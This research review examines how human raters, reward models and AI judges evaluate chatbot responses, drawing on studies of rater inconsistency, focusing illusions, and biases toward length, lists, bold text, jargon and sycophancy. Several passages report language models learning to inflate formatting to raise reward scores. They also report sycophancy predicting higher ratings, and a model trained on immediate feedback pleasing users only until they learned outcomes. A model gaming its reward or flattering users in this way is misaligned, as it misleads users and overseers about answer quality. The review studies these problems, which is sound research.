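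People took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore gave some indication of how much closer one bar was, whereas a single choice indicated little more than which bar was closer. Judging an angle is very different from judging an essay, so these results show only that attention and timing can be measured in a simple comparison.

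### Whether raters have a stable preference

Xing assumes that raters would reach a definite verdict if they considered everything. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often would not, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person in their data rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

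In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were, removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Those raters had also judged the prompts less harmful than the others did, by about 13 points out of 100, so their inconsistency did not simply average out.

This shows that the choice of raters matters a lot, but not that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues had no independent benchmark for harm, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. The link between consistency and severity may also be partly due to the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

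Repeated comparisons look somewhat more consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Raters may also keep poor track of choices they have just made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then, on some trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps. Yet in 34.5% of the swaps, their written reasons matched the response they had actually picked, so they retained some memory of the choice. The swap also came after the choice and left only one response on the screen, which does not happen in ordinary rating work. The experiment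 is better evidence that people are poor at monitoring their choices than that the choices are arbitrary.

Defenders of the usual method can reply that people with a real preference can still give varying answers. On a random-utility view, someone who chooses A over B in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley–Terry model can measure it. The repeated comparisons fit this view. If we ignore ties, a person who favoured one side 80% of the time would agree with their earlier choice in 68% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many judgments, but object that it does not separate weak preferences from answers with no preference behind them, or from answers that vary with wording and presentation order.

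The reply is weaker against a focusing illusion, because averaging removes an influence only if it pushes in different directions on different occasions. If every rater sees the same layout and it draws attention to length, it always pushes in the same direction. In the worked example, A would win about 17% of comparisons no matter how often raters repeated them. Those raters would make the same choice again 72% of the time, slightly more often than the people who came back after three days.

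### Changes to the rating task

Asking people to score each response alone might help, because differences between responses would not stand out. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both scores and comparisons from people for 500 pairs of responses. The two methods disagreed in about 59% of cases, mostly because one of them produced a tie, and favoured opposite responses in only 14%. The raters' explanations do not establish that comparison favours superficial features. Bansal and colleagues write that people cared more about accuracy when comparing, but in one of their examples, the people comparing favoured a response for its density, while the people scoring marked it down for the same quality.

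The clearest evidence for using single scores comes from AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues rewrote the losing response in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the judges' side-by-side verdicts but only 9% of the verdicts based on single scores. Part of the gap may arise because judges make fewer distinctions when they give single scores. In the same study, judges gave responses of equal quality identical single scores roughly 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, but declared a tie in fewer than 8% of side-by-side comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that AI judges pick winners between responses whose average single scores barely differ. People may respond differently, and scoring items alone has its own distortions,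 as in the example of the scarf and the coat.

Another proposal is to record how long raters take, which standard datasets for training language models do not yet include (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*). Their method treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold, so a quick choice indicates a strong preference. It recovered average preferences better than choices alone did, in simulated data and in an experiment where people chose between rewards available at different times. Neither test involved ratings of AI responses.

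Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested response times on such ratings in *ResponseRank*, using comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, and found that they were not a useful sign of how strong a preference was. Agreement between raters worked better and raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by three percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the timings were unclear because the workers also had to answer other questions about each pair. A focusing illusion would add another problem, because a rater who immediately sees that one response is longer may choose it quickly without noticing its error. A method based on response times would then treat this careless choice as a strong preference.

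Developers could also try to change how raters reach their choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths. A person could prefer the path that collected more points, or the path that showed better decisions, which might have earned little so far but led towards the goal. Learning algorithms differ in which basis for preference they assume.

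The researchers tried to push people towards one basis or the other by showing them the relevant figure for each path, training them to calculate it, or rewording the question. The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended basis, compared with a control group's.

| Change to the task | People in each group | Towards points collected | Towards better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
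| Displaying the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

In most cases, an algorithm that assumed the intended basis also learned a reward that led to good play more often. But training people to count points in the same game made the learned reward worse. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers reworded the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points collected and where the path ended, but the only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions. Most groups had nine or ten people, so the failures are hard to interpret. None of the experiments involved a chatbot.

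Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. But an instruction can make choices fit an algorithm better by narrowing people's attention. They worded one question, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to focus people on the rewards within the path. Someone who follows it will ignore where the path leads, even if they care more about that. In the game, the researchers could check for this distortion because they had set the true rewards. A developer who asked raters which answer was more accurate might draw their attention away from length, as Gallup's transition question drew people's attention away from politics. Without known true rewards to compare against, the developer would not know whether accuracy was now getting too much weight relative to clarity or a missing safety warning.

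## Which features of AI responses raters and reward models favour

Raters tend to favour longer answers, lists and headings, and to mark down refusals. Reward models often favour some visible features more than people do. A focusing illusion could produce this pattern, but other explanations fit much of it as well.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of what people say they want with what they reward. It analyses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first used sliders to say how much attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity mattered to them. Up to four language models then answered each person's opening prompt, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100, which produced 29,347 rated answers.

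Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer and compared answers to the same prompt, so that differences between people and topics wouldn't distort the results. They also controlled for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how many points higher or lower ratings were when a feature was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly a typical difference between answers to the same prompt.

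| Feature | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution markers, such as advice to seek professional help | +0.05 |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Features without a slider, including length, lists and refusals, explained about as much of the variation in ratings as the seven text measures that Chen and colleagues designed to match the sliders.

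The models had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words. An extra sentence in an answer that short may well say something useful, so the result may not carry over to answers of several hundred words. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of the same people back in September 2025 to compare four newer models. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, but these answers were also short, with averages between 262 and 355 characters across the models. With length held constant, the best predictor of a high rating was how specific an AI grader judged the model's responses to be, followed by how sycophantic it judged them to be.

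Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority gave more weight to the matching text measure. On average, an increase of one standard deviation in stated importance went with an increase of only 0.09 rating points in that weight (standard error 0.08), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Poor measures may partly explain this. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalized words, which a false answer can contain as easily as a true one. It was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer. Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, based on how well other participants thought each model performed on the attribute. This time the figure was 0.93, with a standard error of 0.23. People who cared relatively more about safety, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others perceived as safe.

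A general liking for good models does not fully explain this result, because the relationship disappeared when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the models' perceived strength on a different attribute. However, models that people perceived as strong on one attribute were usually strong on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92. The second measure also averaged many people's opinions, so it may have worked better partly because it was less noisy.

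Visible features may influence what people perceive. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, though the association was weak. However, they were rating how "factual and informative" each answer was, so a longer answer could deserve a higher score for being more informative without being more accurate.

These results suggest that developers learn little about how long an answer should be by asking people about broad values. People's written comments were more helpful. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Asking directly about length might therefore work better than a slider for helpfulness. Asking people why they chose an answer is a less promising way to detect the influence of length, because their reasons closely followed the attributes they perceived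 and had little connection with the features of the text.

Even specific requests did little to improve predictions of an individual's ratings. A general model that ignored who was rating correctly predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a better general model raised it by 1.11 points.

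### Differences between datasets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found features automatically, whereas Chen and colleagues chose theirs in advance. They converted both responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learned to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which the feature was strong, and another model checked the description against further pairs. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant.

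They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena (LMArena), headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. Many of those refusals were appropriate, and the winning response often contained unsafe material. In HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. Jokes and informal language raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF and PRISM.

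A joke presumably stands out in all of these datasets, so that cannot explain why it helps a response in some and hurts it in others. A focusing illusion would affect how much a joke counts, but whether it counts for or against the response would depend largely on the setting and the audience.

How developers produce responses also limits which preferences raters can express. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In another dataset, Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect different values, so they differed more in content. Participants in both received the same instruction to start conversations about their values. Reward models trained on the two datasets would therefore learn about different attributes, even if the raters wanted the same things.

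Some of the associations are misleading. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability had a 34-point lower chance of winning. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, rather than that raters disliked it. They cannot show that any of the features caused people's choices. Whatever the cause, a reward model can learn to penalize sustainability, even in answers where it is relevant.

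### What reward models add

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how people and reward models respond to length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote a response to contain more of it, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any general side effects of rewriting would be present in both. They took the majority of three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and scored the same pairs with four reward models.

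Across the five features, an increase in a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with those of the reward models. People preferred the lengthened response 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the reward models. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models also favoured vague responses far more often than people did, although the human judges for vagueness were the researchers themselves. But the reward models favoured the more structured version about as often as people did, roughly 90% of the time, and favoured sycophantic responses slightly less often.

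The training data may explain part of the excess. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. Such patterns may be easier for a reward model to learn than the quality of an argument.

A small amount of biased data can greatly increase a reward model's preference for lists or bold text. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on tens of thousands of comparisons without lists, and it chose the version with a list in 51% of test pairs that were otherwise the same. When they added pairs in which the version with a list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the model chose the list in 77.5% of test pairs. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text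 raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

Language models that Zhang and colleagues trained with these reward models produced more bold text and lists. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring fresh responses during training than when it scored a single batch beforehand. Format is easier to change than content is to improve, so a language model can raise its score by changing the format first. Kirk and colleagues saw a similar change after training a model on PRISM ratings without a separate reward model. Its opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model.

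AI judges can add biases of their own. When GPT-4 compared responses, 43% of those it preferred contained bold text, compared with 17% of those it rejected. For human votes on Chatbot Arena, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 also favours emojis and links and that people do not, although the human votes leaned towards both by about a tenth of a percentage point. When two responses were otherwise identical, GPT-4 Turbo chose the one with emojis or links about 87% of the time.

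### Corrections to reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with more training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They then trained the reward models to keep preferring the other response. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward model chose the version with more of the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
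|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |

With the added pairs, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test barely changed. But only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were large enough to distinguish from chance. Because the added pairs always count against the feature, they can make a reward model penalise it too much. This may have happened with structure and sycophancy, which the reward models had not overvalued before.

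Zhang and colleagues first deleted every pair that contained bold text or lists, but this removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse. They had more success with a reward model that produces separate scores for quality and format. Training discourages the quality score from varying with the amount of bold text or the number of list items, so that the format score reflects these instead. This reduced the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss on other tests.

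A 50% preference for more structured responses is the right target only if formatting has no value. In comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more structured responses about 90% of the time, perhaps because those responses were easier to use. If so, correcting the preference to 50% would remove something people have good reason to want.

Movva and colleagues instead reversed up to 1,000 LMArena votes, typically ones in which an unsafe response had beaten a refusal. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, and its other results did not get worse. Guessing would score 25% on the safety test. Reversing votes replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's, rather than recovering what the voters would have wanted on reflection. This is easier to defend for dangerous requests than for the length of an answer.

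### The focusing illusion and its rivals

Longer answers may win simply because they contain more useful content. Neither the PRISM ratings nor the follow-up by Kirk and colleagues can rule this out, because both used answers that naturally differed in content as well as length. Movva and colleagues can rule out length as the reason formatted answers did well, but they can't rule out that formatting made the answers easier to read.

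In a better test, Bharadwaj and colleagues instructed a language model to lengthen a response and change nothing else, and people preferred the shorter version about two-thirds of the time. This suggests that raters usually favour longer responses because of other features that come with length. A focusing illusion is still possible, because it could also make people give too much weight to an attribute they dislike. Someone comparing two answers that differ mainly in length might overestimate how much the extra words would annoy them in ordinary use.

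The results for jargon also favour an explanation based on content. Responses with jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data but only about a fifth of the time in the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature made it more salient, but greater attention should strengthen a preference, and this one reversed. Perhaps people like the expertise that often accompanies jargon but dislike the jargon itself. The two sets of pairs also came from different prompts and raters, which could account for some of the change.

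Another possibility is that raters use length as a cue to qualities they can't easily check. Such a rater may wrongly believe that the longer answer is more accurate, whereas a rater with a focusing illusion could know that it is less accurate and still give accuracy too little weight. This is the same distinction as the one between wrong facts and wrong weights in the California study.

The PRISM ratings look somewhat more like the use of length as a cue to accuracy, since participants perceived longer answers as more factual and the reasons they gave matched those perceptions. But participants reported their perceptions and reasons after choosing, and may have given a favourite answer high marks for everything. Chen and colleagues did not check accuracy independently, so they cannot tell whether length was a good cue. They cite a 2024 study by Tom Hosking and others, which had a benchmark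 for accuracy and found that people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. This is a mistaken belief about the responses rather than a mistake in how much weight to give a feature.

Judging answers by length can be sensible when checking them would take too long and longer answers are usually better. It becomes a problem in training because a language model can learn to write longer answers that are no more accurate, so length is no longer a reliable sign of quality.

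The reward model may also create the excess itself. The rewritten pairs support this explanation for length and jargon, because the reward models favoured both more than people did. A developer who looked only at the reward model's scores could therefore blame raters for a bias they don't have. The reward model cannot explain the ratings in PRISM or the votes on LMArena, which came directly from people.

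*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a preference among human voters that neither a reward model nor useful content can explain. It used votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer, which appeared almost at once, instead of having the model write a new one, which appeared gradually. The paper identified 265 stored texts that had received votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the same texts incorrect more often when they appeared at once.

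The text was equally accurate both times, so at least some of these judgments must have been mistaken. Narrow attention is only one possible cause. Visitors may have used speed as another cue, assuming that an instant answer involved less work, or they may have skimmed the answer because it arrived as a block. The site could replay an answer only when someone had already entered the same prompt, and ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers it could have replayed. Many of the repeated prompts were short questions, such as one asking for the capital of France.

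Replayed answers received a thumbs-up 3.0 percentage points less often when the answer alongside was being written gradually, but only 1.4 points less often when both were replays. The usual rate was 5.6%. This fits a remark in *compar:IA* by Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) that comparing models side by side makes their differences more salient, but no one recorded what visitors were looking at. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they judged AI responses, and found that people read preferred and rejected responses differently. That alone cannot show whether attention shaped the preference or the reverse.

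### Ratings before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (2025) comes closest to providing the missing benchmark, a better-informed judgment to compare with the first. People used a chatbot, decided whether to buy something and immediately rated their satisfaction. They rated it again after learning more about the outcome. The experiment included one model trained on immediate feedback and another on simulated hindsight, feedback that took later consequences into account.

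People rated the model trained on immediate feedback slightly higher at first, but their satisfaction with it fell sharply once they knew more (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹). Immediate ratings can therefore be a poor guide to what people will think later, and training on them can produce a chatbot that users like only at first.

People gave the second rating using facts they did not have when they gave the first, so the drop is not evidence of a focusing illusion in particular. A buyer who discovers that a product lacks a promised feature will be less satisfied, even if they had given proper weight to everything they knew before.
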